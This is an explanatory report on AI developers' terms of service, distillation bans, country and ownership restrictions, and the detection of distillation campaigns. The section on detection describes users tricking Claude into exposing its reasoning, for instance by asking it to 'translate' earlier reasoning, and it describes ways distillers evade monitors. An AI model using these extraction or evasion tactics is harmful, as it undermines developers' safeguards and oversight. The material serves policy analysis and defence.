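# Terms of Service and Acceptable Use Policies as a Cross-Border Governance Instrument for AI

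## What are AI usage terms, and why do they matter beyond a developer's own country?

AI usage terms are the rules a company sets for using its AI models. They usually consist of terms of service and an acceptable use policy. The terms of service are the contract a user accepts in order to use a model through the developer's website, app or API (an interface for software, explained below). The acceptable use policy, which is either part of that contract or attached to it, lists forbidden uses. A company's lawyers write these private documents, no parliament votes on them, and the company can change them, often on thirty days' notice or less. Yet they apply to customers in every country where the company sells access. If someone abroad uses an American model to write malware or train a rival model, the developer's contract may well be the first rule they break, and it is probably the one that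 somebody can act on fastest.

### How a user accepts the terms

Accepting an AI developer's terms takes almost no effort. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover ChatGPT and the company's other services for individuals outside Europe, a person agrees by using the service. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has the same rule in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and makes its acceptable use policy part of the agreement. Businesses can accept almost as easily. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI accepted a click on "I agree", a signed order form or use of the service. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract starts when the customer first consents electronically or first gets access, whichever comes earlier. An engineer with authority to sign for an employer could therefore bind the whole company by sending one test request.

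A business's location determines which Anthropic company it contracts with and which law governs the contract. Businesses in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary under Irish law. Businesses everywhere else, including a software firm in Nairobi or Jakarta, contract with the American parent under California law.

### A model on someone else's computer

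An API is the interface through which other software sends requests to a model that stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers. For example, a translation app on a phone in Nairobi can send the user's sentence to a model in a data centre and display the translation it returns, so the app doesn't need to contain a language model. A request and its answer together are called an exchange, and developers report the size of a misuse campaign by the number of exchanges.

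This arrangement gives the developer control over each customer's access. A model consists mainly of parameters, billions of numbers that turn an input into an output, and customers of a closed model never receive them. The developer can therefore withdraw the model by rejecting a customer's requests, with no copy to recall. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run them without the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy keeps working even if the developer declares the licence revoked.

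In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, contrast technical with legal enforcement. They point out that the provider of a closed model can monitor accounts and revoke access when it sees misuse. The contracts give providers broad discretion to do this. Anthropic may suspend a business customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer has broken the rules, and may end an individual's access at any time without notice. A person who thinks OpenAI closed their account by mistake can appeal, but the appeal goes to OpenAI's own support team.

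### Who has a contract with whom

Suppose a programmer in Jakarta wants Claude to find an error in some code. If the programmer's firm has its own account with Anthropic, the only contract is between those two companies, and Anthropic receives the request directly. Most other routes add at least one company in between, and the contracts no longer match the path of the request.

Suppose the programmer uses a coding tool built by a start-up in Singapore, and the start-up pays Anthropic for API access. The programmer has a contract with the start-up, and the start-up has one with Anthropic, but the programmer may have no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic therefore holds the customer responsible for all activity under its account and requires the customer's users to follow the same policies. It may also suspend the customer for what a user did, so one user's violation could in principle take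 the whole tool offline. OpenAI's terms include a milder step for end users who have their own accounts. OpenAI may ask the business customer to suspend the offender, and may suspend the offender itself if the customer doesn't act promptly.

If the programmer's firm uses Claude through Bedrock, a cloud service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that offers models from many developers, it has two contracts, one with AWS and one with Anthropic. The firm needs an AWS account, and AWS holds it responsible for that account, including for whatever its end users do. Anthropic sells the Claude models on its own commercial terms, according to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under AWS's *Request access to models*, the firm accepts the seller's licence when it sends its first request to such a model.

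Most first-time customers must also describe their intended use and give a website address before they can reach Claude on Bedrock. AWS opens access as soon as they submit the form, so the form serves more to record the intended use than to screen it. Their prompts then run on machines that AWS manages. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, Anthropic normally has no access to the prompts or answers there, so it cannot read exchanges that might break its rules. The exception is certain "Covered Models", whose traffic Anthropic may keep and review.

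The same catalogue includes Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. AWS is the seller, and the customer accepts additional terms for each model. Usage terms from outside the United States can also apply to customers in other countries.

The last route causes most of the trouble. A programmer in Shanghai, where Anthropic does not offer commercial access, might use a proxy reseller, a business that sells access through accounts held in other names. The reseller forwards the programmer's request through one of its accounts and passes the answer back, so Anthropic or the cloud platform sees what looks like a customer in a permitted country. The programmer has an agreement with the reseller. The reseller, or whoever's name is on the account, has one with Anthropic and is breaking it, since Anthropic forbids unapproved resale. Anthropic could try to argue that the programmer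 also accepted its terms by using the service, but the programmer may never have seen them. Henderson and Lemley think that terms of service bind, at most, the parties who deal with the AI company.

If a programmer posts an AI model's answer on a public website, a stranger can copy it and use it for anything, including training a competing model. The stranger never agreed to any restriction, and copying the text doesn't bind them to the programmer's contract with the developer.

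### Distillation

Engineers can copy a model's abilities without its parameters through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Suppose an engineer asks a strong model for the new price of an 80-euro coat after a 15 per cent discount. The model answers that 15 per cent of 80 is 12 and 80 minus 12 is 68, so the coat costs 68 euros. The engineer saves the question and answer as a pair. During training, software gives the question to a weaker model and slightly adjusts that model's parameters to make the saved answer more likely. The steps matter as much as the final price because the weaker model learns the method as well as the result. It learns almost nothing from one pair, so engineers collect very large numbers of them.

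Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, explains that "distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Engineers traditionally trained a smaller "student" model on the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gave to every possible output, which carry more information than the chosen answer alone. Outside customers usually get only the teacher's text. The term is now used more loosely to include training on that text and using the stronger model to grade the weaker model's attempts.

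Distillation is common and not disreputable in itself. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of abusing the method through more than 16 million exchanges, but it also describes distillation as widely used and legitimate, since developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Sokhansanj recounts Elon Musk's court testimony that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent and that AI companies generally do this to one another. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Michael Kratsios, President Trump's technology adviser, has called legitimate distillation vital to open innovation while condemning covert copying on an industrial scale.

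Whether distillation is acceptable depends largely on permission. An engineer who distils a model with its owner's consent breaks no promise to the owner. Distillation is unauthorised when the developer of the stronger model has forbidden it in its usage terms, so the same pair about the coat could come from either kind. Sokhansanj thinks calling the forbidden kind "theft" overstates what happens, because the distiller never obtains the parameters or the source code, but gets answers of a kind that any paying customer could get. If that is right, the case against unauthorised distillation depends heavily on the contract and on what such a contract can do.

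### A promise, a refusal and a borrowed standard

It can do three quite different things, and debates about usage terms often run them together.

Usage terms are a customer's promise not to do certain things, and a court may enforce that promise. A developer who finds a breach can ask a judge or an arbitrator for money or for an order to stop. When Henderson and Lemley surveyed the field in 2025, they found that developers had suspended accounts, but they found none that had tried to enforce its terms through monetary penalties or an injunction. They suspect this is because the terms are legally weak, since developers probably hold no copyright in what their models write. Even with a sound claim, a developer needs a defendant who agreed to the terms, can be identified, and has something to lose.

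A developer can also refuse service after a breach, without going to court. Its power to do so comes from controlling the machines, and the contract adds protection against customers who might otherwise sue over lost business. Anthropic, for instance, disclaims all liability for losses that a suspension causes. Refusing service is easy for the developer, but it can harm others. A developer acting on suspicion will sometimes cut off the wrong customer, and Henderson and Lemley note that monitoring means examining material that may be confidential.

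A legislature can also write a law whose meaning depends on a company's terms, which gives the company an unusual role in deciding what a government may punish. The clearest example is a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). Its definition of a "model extraction attack" includes extracting a closed model's capabilities in violation of terms that specifically prohibit using its outputs to train another model. Training that complies with the terms would not count. If a developer deleted its ban on training, that part of the definition would no longer cover its model. The bill's definition of an illicit account seller likewise depends on the location restrictions in the developer's contract.

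A House committee advanced the bill unanimously. In June, its sponsor, Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered the same definitions as an amendment to a larger bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports the bill in general but objects that the definition is too broad and relies too heavily on violations of terms of service.

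California law requires AI developers to include a specific term in their licences. As Henderson and Lemley describe the state's AI Transparency Act, a developer that licenses its system to another company must contractually require that company to preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If the developer learns that the licensee has disabled the marking, it has 96 hours to revoke the licence.

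### Why refusal crosses borders more easily than law

A state can pass a law about conduct anywhere in the world, but its police, bailiffs and regulators can generally act only on its own territory unless another government consents or helps. A US court can order a company in Shanghai to pay damages, but if the company ignores the order, the winner has to find assets in the United States or in a country whose courts will honour the judgment. Sanctions have the same limit. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would let the President freeze an offender's property if it is in the United States, comes into the country or is held by a US person. That could hurt a foreign company that needs American banks, suppliers or customers, but it might have little effect on a small reseller that has none of these.

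A developer can refuse foreign users on its own because their requests come to it. Anthropic can turn away a request from Shanghai by the same means as a domestic one, and no Chinese court or official has to cooperate. A developer can also refuse customers based on ownership as well as location. Anthropic withholds commercial access from customers in China and from subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever they are.

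This reach is limited because a developer can refuse only the users it recognises, and proxy resellers sell access that hides who the users are. Anthropic reported that one proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. A ban also stops only future use. The user keeps the answers already received, which may already be in another model's training data.

Whether usage terms work abroad depends on which of their three functions is being used (the enforceable promise, the refusal of service or the standard borrowed by statute) and against whom. A named business customer with an office in California, an anonymous reseller, a laboratory that bought its access through that reseller and a stranger who found the outputs online are in very different positions. Any assessment also has to consider the burden on everyone else who uses the models.

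## What do the terms forbid, and whom do they shut out?

*The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined 86 widely available AI tools and found that all of them had terms. Hardly any users read what they agree to. In one earlier study that the paper cites, 0.2 per cent of internet users opened the terms. The great majority of providers had kept the right to change their terms at any time, a right users do not get, so any comparison needs dates. Anthropic's current acceptable use policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a record kept by the tracking service ConductAtlas. OpenAI's took effect eight days later.

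### Forbidden uses

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) overlap heavily, but they draw several lines in different places.

| Subject | Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training other models | No training of an AI model on outputs without prior authorisation | No use of models or outputs to produce training material or feedback for substitutes for OpenAI's models |
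| Cyberattack | No finding or exploiting of weaknesses without the system owner's permission; no malware | No breach or compromise of another's system; no malicious or abusive cyber activity |
| Weapons | No design, production or testing, including software for targeting and fire control | No development, procurement or use, whether conventional, chemical, biological or nuclear |
| Surveillance | No tracking of people without consent; no predictive policing; no censorship for a government | No facial recognition databases without consent; no real-time remote biometric identification in public |
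| Influence operations | No fake personas, disguised networks of outlets or hidden sponsorship | No political campaigning, lobbying, election interference or impersonation |

Whether a request breaks the cyberattack rule can depend on a fact the developer can't see. A tester in Lagos hired by a bank to find holes in its network may ask Claude exactly what an intruder would ask. Anthropic permits the tester's work because the bank agreed to it, and runs a verification programme for people whose legitimate requests its automatic safeguards would otherwise block. The detailed cyberattack section dates only from September 2025. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) links the section to the spread of AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on a computer and so make abuse easier to scale.

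The surveillance rules have most effect where local law permits what the developer forbids. A contractor that flags social media posts for a government censor may be acting lawfully at home, but Anthropic forbids it from using Claude for the work. OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic on politics. It forbids political campaigning itself, while Anthropic's rules mostly concern deception, so a candidate in Ghana who wants help with an honest leaflet would have more trouble with OpenAI's policy.

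Both companies can relax their rules for governments. Anthropic may agree tailored restrictions with "certain governmental customers" if it judges the safeguards adequate. OpenAI reviews national security, police and intelligence uses case by case, and it supports those that, among other things, "strengthen democratic governance". Neither policy confines these exceptions to American agencies. But a foreign defence ministry that wants the same treatment as an American one has to persuade the company, because it has no rule to appeal to.

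### The ban on training other models

The ban on copying by distillation is older than the current dispute with China. In March 2023, OpenAI (2023) barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models, and the company's consumer terms still contain a similar single line. The November 2026 policy is far more specific, and its added detail reflects how engineers now train models.

OpenAI's new wording forbids using its models' scores, rankings or corrections for training, or using its models to select training data. A laboratory therefore breaks the rules if it has an OpenAI model score its own model's answers and uses those scores in training, even if it wrote the questions itself and copied none of OpenAI's text. A data-labelling firm in Manila that does the scoring for the laboratory is also in breach, even if it never trains a model. So is a company that collects an OpenAI model's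 answers for an ordinary product test and later hands them over for training. Customers may still use the models for research, software development and benchmarking within these limits.

OpenAI justifies the clause on safety grounds, saying that training on its outputs can pass on a model's abilities without the safeguards. That concern is real, but the clause addresses it poorly because it bans models that could substitute for OpenAI's products, regardless of risk. It forbids even a carefully safeguarded rival but might allow a dangerous specialised model that didn't compete with anything OpenAI sells. The clause seems mainly to protect OpenAI's business, with some safety benefit.

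Anthropic's wording raises a different problem because it has more than one version. Its business contract prohibits training competing models. Its acceptable use policy, which forms part of that contract, prohibits using outputs to train "an AI model" without authorisation, and doesn't mention competition. A bank in Nairobi might have Claude sort 50,000 customer complaints into categories, then use the results to train a small program to sort them more cheaply. The program wouldn't compete with anything Anthropic sells, so the narrower clause would allow it, but the broader clause, read literally, would require authorisation. The bank could point out that the broader clause's examples, "model scraping" and "model distillation", suggest it is aimed at more serious conduct, but a cautious lawyer would ask Anthropic first.

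OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) expressly let customers use outputs to develop models intended mainly to classify or organise data. The 2025 version of its business agreement replaced that wording with a defined term, "Permitted Exception", and the new policy leaves that exception in place.

### Lists of countries

Each developer's contract has a clause that repeats restrictions in trade law. OpenAI, for instance, forbids individual users from using its services in or for the benefit of any country under a US embargo, or for anyone with whom the law restricts dealings. The contracts also shut out people whom governments have not.

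The lists of supported countries go further. OpenAI's list of places where it supports its API omits mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It includes Taiwan and Singapore, but also Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, so it is not a ranking of governments by their respect for rights. A customer who uses the API from an unlisted place, or offers it to people there, risks being blocked or suspended. On that wording, a Kenyan engineer on a business trip to Shanghai is in breach if she uses the API from her hotel.

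The companies don't exclude the same places. Anthropic's *Where can I access Claude?* omits Afghanistan and the Central African Republic, which OpenAI supports. A start-up in Bangui can therefore build on OpenAI's models but not on Claude, presumably through no fault of its own. Neither list gives a reason for each country, so the founders can't tell whether the obstacle is law, fraud, cost or low priority.

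A developer can also keep a list in its contract for a long time before enforcing it fully. OpenAI had limited use to supported countries since at least March 2023, but it was June 2024 before it warned developers in China that it would start blocking their access the following month, as Bloomberg reported from screenshots on social media. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reportedly Moving to Block Chinese Access to AI Tools* describes the step as enforcement of an existing policy and quotes OpenAI on "additional steps to block API traffic" from unsupported regions. For more than a year, some Chinese developers had been building on a service they had no contractual right to use. Chinese AI companies responded by urging those developers to switch to the companies' own models.

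### Owners as well as addresses

A ban based only on location does not stop a Chinese company from opening an office in a permitted country and buying access there. Anthropic closed this loophole, at least on paper, in September 2025, when its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations whose ownership subjects them to control from an unsupported region, wherever they operate. This includes any entity more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in such regions.

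Anthropic gave two main reasons for the rule. Chinese law can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services against their leaders' wishes, and a subsidiary abroad may not be able to resist. Such companies could also use Claude to improve their own models by distillation. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive, speaking to the *Financial Times*, put the lost revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The rule also serves Anthropic's commercial interests by keeping potential rivals away from its best models, and it coincides with the company's lobbying for stronger export controls.

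In a simple case, a group with headquarters in Hangzhou owns all of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 60 per cent of a software firm in Singapore. Local investors own the other 40 per cent. The firm has a Singaporean address, staff and bank account, but the group indirectly owns 60 per cent of it. That is more than half, so the firm can't use Claude.

Suppose the Singapore firm buys 60 per cent of a smaller company in Kuala Lumpur. Multiplying the stakes gives the Hangzhou group 60 per cent of 60 per cent, or 36 per cent, which is below the threshold. Yet the group controls the Singapore firm, which controls the one in Kuala Lumpur. Anthropic's announcement contains no formula for such chains, but its test is control, and majority ownership is only an example of that, so the Malaysian company is probably barred too. A stake well under half could also matter if it came with the power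 to appoint the board.

A Chinese entrepreneur who lives in Singapore and personally owns a company there is a harder case, because the 50 per cent example concerns owners that are companies headquartered in an unsupported region, not individuals. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), Anthropic's later update, in November 2026, clarifies which people and businesses the regional restrictions cover. In doubtful cases, Anthropic can also ask business customers to verify their identity and their use of the service, and they must cooperate with reasonable requests.

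OpenAI could treat the same Singapore firm differently. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Google were supplying AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon has put the parent companies on its "1260H" list of firms it accuses of ties to China's military, an accusation Alibaba and Tencent have publicly rejected. Both American companies confirmed the sales, which *Il Sole 24 Ore* describes as legal. OpenAI said it does not allow direct access from within China but does authorise certain Chinese-owned companies to use its tools elsewhere. The Next Web's *The Singapore side door* adds that US rules at the time blocked direct access to a handful of the most advanced models but did not impose a blanket ban on Chinese-headquartered firms.

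So one American developer could bar a subsidiary that two others would accept, and even with OpenAI the subsidiary's position wasn't secure. OODA Loop's *OpenAI and Google sell AI models to blacklisted China groups* reports that OpenAI, after the newspaper contacted it, said it had suspended API access for Alibaba-affiliated users the month before. A Chinese-owned customer may meet every location requirement OpenAI publishes and still depend on the company's judgement for access.

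Under the January 2026 business terms quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, such a customer is also liable for everything its affiliates, including its parent, do when they access the services under its agreement. If engineers at the Hangzhou headquarters log in through the Singapore firm's account, the Singapore firm is liable for what they do.

### Clouds and resellers

Anthropic's acceptable use policy also applies when customers get Claude through cloud platforms or authorised resellers. The terms Anthropic (2024) issued for Claude on Google's cloud included the usual ban on training competing models and limited use to Anthropic's supported countries. Customers must also obey the cloud provider's policies, so in practice the stricter rule applies where the two differ.

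Providers' terms differ in whom they shut out. Google sells its own models to Singapore units of Chinese groups, and its cloud also hosts Claude. Such a unit could be entitled to use Gemini but barred from using Claude on the same platform. Il Sole 24 Ore names Hong Kong and Singapore as places where American models reach Chinese subsidiaries, but Hong Kong is not on OpenAI's current list of supported API locations, so any OpenAI access there would have to rest on some other arrangement.

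The word "region" can mislead here, because cloud companies use it for the place where their computers process data. In *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are*, Anthropic offers businesses the choice of keeping storage and processing within a particular geographic region. A hospital group might choose a European region to satisfy privacy rules. That choice does not affect who may be a customer. A Chinese-owned firm that selects a data centre in Singapore is still Chinese-owned, because the selection changes neither a firm's ownership nor the country it is based in.

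Developers have recently tightened the rules for businesses that pass on access to their models. Since 20 November 2026, any service that gives other people direct access to OpenAI's models has needed the company's review and approval beforehand. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that a travel app that uses a model to plan itineraries does not need approval on that ground alone, though the rest of the policy still applies to it. A website where customers pick a model from a menu and send it any request they like presumably does need approval. Anthropic's ban on unauthorised resale specifically mentions services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, which lets them resell access bought for a flat monthly fee.

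According to the change log in its policy, OpenAI required developers to register their applications for approval until November 2022, when it switched to monitoring for violations. It now requires approval again, but only for intermediaries, whose customers it cannot easily see. This may not keep excluded users out, since proxy resellers are unlikely to apply.

### Licences without a switch

All these exclusions depend on the developer still running the model. The maker of an open-weight model can write the same prohibitions into a licence, but it cannot reject requests from people who have downloaded the model and run it themselves.

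The licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model Meta released in July 2023, came with an acceptable use policy that forbade military uses and espionage. If someone broke the rules, Meta could terminate their licence, and they then had to delete the model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted a Llama model with 13 billion parameters into a military tool called ChatBIT. Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and contrary to its policy, and played down the importance of a single, outdated model. Meta had no account to suspend, and the work came to light only because the researchers had described it in an academic paper.

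A few days later Meta announced an exception to its own ban on military use, allowing American government agencies and their contractors to use Llama for national security work. That same month it confirmed that the exception also covered the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In September 2025 it extended access to NATO and more US allies in Europe and Asia.

Licence terms for large businesses are easier to enforce than bans on military use, because a large business is easy to find, employs lawyers and has money to lose. Llama 2's licence required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate one. In a 2026 report, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party note that new licences for Chinese open-weight models similarly oblige some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committees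 regard this as the start of a strategy in which models that are cheap to adopt later become expensive to depend on. The licensor still has to know that a company is using its model, and the committees point out that a firm can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin.

The same report mentions that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, American companies could themselves be shut out of those models.

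### A ban from the other side

Very occasionally, a company reportedly bans its own staff from doing something that a foreign developer's terms also forbid. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, reportedly told its AI researchers in 2023 not to distil rival models. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*, relays this from the technology publication *The Information* and adds that Zhang accepted slower progress as a result. Several smaller Chinese competitors have since overtaken ByteDance's models. By August 2026, ByteDance was the only major Chinese laboratory that Anthropic had not accused of distillation.

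This evidence is thin, because the account rests on one publication's reporting and the absence of an accusation doesn't prove that the staff obeyed. If the account is accurate, ByteDance gave up an advantage before any American developer had publicly threatened it with more than a closed account. It may have done so out of respect for the terms, worry about its large business abroad, or a belief that a laboratory learns more by doing its own work. Its restraint has not earned it better access to Claude. The *Financial Times*, as cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*, named ByteDance among the groups that could be affected by the 2025 ownership rule, which applies regardless of how a company has behaved.

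## How do developers detect users who break the terms from abroad?

A developer can't enforce a ban on Chinese-owned customers, or on training rival models, until it works out who is breaking it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, an outline of how its investigators work, lists the steps: detect suspicious activity, investigate it, work out who is behind it "where the evidence allows", and ban the accounts. Leads come from automatic tools, enforcement staff, partner companies and public sources. Developers publish few details of the tools, presumably because violators could use them to avoid detection. Much of what outsiders know about the tools' likely accuracy therefore comes from independent researchers working with public data.

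### Reading one request at a time

The simplest tool is a classifier, a program that reads a request and estimates whether it belongs to a forbidden category. Classifiers work best when the violation is visible in the text. Many distillers, for instance, want a model's reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer. Claude doesn't normally show customers its full trace, so distillers try to trick it into doing so. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users who told Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. One laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which worked. Few ordinary customers have reason to send such requests, so the requests are fairly easy to detect.

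Xu Chao reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that Anthropic puts the false-positive rate of its newest classifier for these attempts below 0.1 per cent. Since 24 September 2026 the company has also charged for requests that its most accurate safeguards block, so a customer still pays when the classifier blocks a request by mistake.

A classifier that reads one request at a time misses any violation that depends on who is asking or what they do with the answer. An example prompt, which Anthropic adapted from those it saw in distillation campaigns, tells Claude that it is "an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge" and asks for insights based on real data, with complete reasoning. A consultant might write the same prompt for ordinary work. Anthropic's investigators could recognise distillation only because variants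 arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

### Why false alarms matter so much

Even an accurate detector can accuse mostly innocent people if violators are rare. Take a developer with 10 million accounts, of which 0.1 per cent, or 10,000, are illicit. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Its detector catches 95 per cent of the illicit accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. It flags 9,500 illicit accounts and 99,900 innocent ones, 109,400 in total, so fewer than 9 in 100 flagged accounts are illicit. The share depends heavily on the false-alarm rate:

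| False-alarm rate | Illicit accounts flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Illicit share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 99,900 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 9,500 | 9,990 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 999 | 90.5% |

Anthropic's figure of 0.1 per cent can't go directly into this table because it appears to be a rate per request, not per account. If a classifier wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 innocent requests, and the errors are independent, a customer who sends 1,000 innocent requests has a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Banning people after a single alarm would therefore remove many of the heaviest legitimate users.

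A developer can reach the bottom row by requiring two separate signs of misuse. If each sign appears in 1 per cent of innocent accounts, and the two are unrelated, both appear in only 0.01 per cent. The developer would catch slightly fewer violators, about 9,000, but around 90 per cent of the accounts it flagged would be illicit. This is the main statistical reason to look for groups. Fifty accounts that ask similar questions and pay with the same card are harder to explain innocently than one unusual account.

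This assumes that the accounts are unrelated. A company that tests Claude from ten of its own accounts will ask similar questions, pay with one card and work at the same hours, all for the same innocent reason. So the remaining mistakes probably affect mostly businesses and researchers with unusual but legitimate workloads.

### Patterns across many requests

*An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a way to test a batch of traffic together, without labelling individual requests. Software converts each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the batch with a reference set of ordinary requests. The batch can come from one account, several accounts or all users over a short period. An alarm means the mix of requests has shifted, even if each one looks harmless.

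*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) applied a similar idea to groups of accounts. Khilar, an independent researcher, added 50 accounts to WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Together, these accounts sent a distillation campaign's questions, but each sent no more than a typical user. Khilar's software summarised every account's topics, subtracted what was normal for the previous month and looked for accounts that deviated in the same direction. It then compared the most coherent group with the most coherent groups of past weeks.

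Methods that judged each account separately caught essentially none of these campaigns. The group methods caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with false alarms in about 2 per cent. When the planted accounts mixed in ordinary questions, the best method still caught them in 50 to 96 per cent of weeks. The hardest campaign to detect used only real users' questions, with useful topics over-represented. It went undetected, but a small student model gained only 2.2 points on a maths test from it, compared with 10.4 from the easily detected version.

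Khilar acknowledges that those results make the method look better than it is. The planted accounts made up between 14 and 50 per cent of the monitored accounts, while 50 accounts among 100,000 would be 0.05 per cent. Khilar found no detector that was both sensitive and reliable when the share was 2.5 per cent or less. A distiller can also start slowly, so that the software learns to treat its traffic as normal. In one test of this tactic, one detector's detection rate fell from 98 to 32 per cent, and two other detectors did worse.

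Ordinary users coordinate too. Hundreds of students with the same homework may send the same problems on the same evening, and a campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than such groups. When Khilar simulated an innocent team running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, one detector flagged the team about as often as it flagged distillation. The software detects a coordinated change of topic, but a person has to find out the reason for it.

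### Shared cards, addresses and timing

Investigators can also link accounts without reading any questions. *EVILCOHORT* (2015) described how criminals who run many online accounts tend to reach them from the same IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. Linking each account to every address that used it reveals clusters of related accounts.

Payment cards can link accounts in the same way, but both kinds of link have weaknesses. A university may put thousands of students behind one IP address, and a careful reseller avoids reusing anything that could connect accounts. In one case that Anthropic describes, the operators used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines.

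In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, including signs to watch for. The agencies recommend checking whether usage fits the type of subscription. A flat monthly plan for one person, for example, shouldn't carry an office's traffic. They also suggest looking for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for volumes typical of a large enterprise. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists further signs from the advisory: similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, and thousands or millions of queries on one topic.

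The agencies accuse six Chinese companies of such campaigns: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the allegations the next day as lacking factual and legal grounds, and called distillation a widely used, neutral technique.

The usage signs also have innocent explanations. A programmer who leaves several AI agents working overnight can use up a subscription on the first day. SecureWorld points out that such rules of thumb can mistake a distiller for a large business customer or a benchmarking project, and vice versa.

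Timing is harder to disguise than a payment card. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, studied only when each request arrived and when its answer ended. If eight programs share 40 accounts, and each program sends a request, waits for the answer, then moves to the next account, no more than eight accounts are ever busy at once. The number of busy accounts also stays steady, because whenever one goes quiet another soon starts. With 40 independent people, that number would fluctuate.

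Timing analysis helps most after another method has identified part of a group. In Khilar's earlier study, one topic-based detector flagged only 12 to 31 per cent of a campaign's accounts, though nearly all the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. In the timing study, Khilar started with 20 per cent of a group and ranked every other account by how well its timing fitted the group's. For several kinds of account-sharing software, the ranking scored between 0.92 and 1.00 after 20 minutes, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is no better than chance. The method failed to find groups planted in real traffic when it had no known members to start from. It also misses distillers who tie each program permanently to one account, although doing so can cut the data they collect by about 40 per cent when the developer's limits are tight.

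Khilar included a legitimate company that spread its work over ten accounts, and the accounts' timing looked exactly like a campaign's. The paper concludes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

### Putting a name to the accounts

To blame a particular organisation, investigators need evidence connecting the accounts to it. When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, it cited IP addresses, data attached to requests, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. It said it had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Its supporting evidence against MiniMax included the timing of the traffic, which fitted the company's published product plans.

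A link to a named employee is hard to dismiss unless somebody planted it. A matching product schedule is weaker evidence, because several companies could have similar schedules. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, but outsiders can't check them because it described its evidence without publishing the underlying records. The Chinese ministry's later denial was directed at the US agencies, which had named the same three companies among others.

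Proxy resellers make attribution much harder because one account can carry many people's requests. Anthropic found one reseller account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. It also reports that some accounts it had linked to Alibaba carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Evidence that a laboratory used an account therefore does not prove that the laboratory sent every request that passed through it.

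The content of a request can also point to the wrong party. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One came from an engineer building a system for a Chinese state-owned enterprise, who believed the answers came from Moonshot's model. From the text alone, the engineer would appear to be a Claude user in an unsupported country, but according to Anthropic, Moonshot chose to send the request to Claude.

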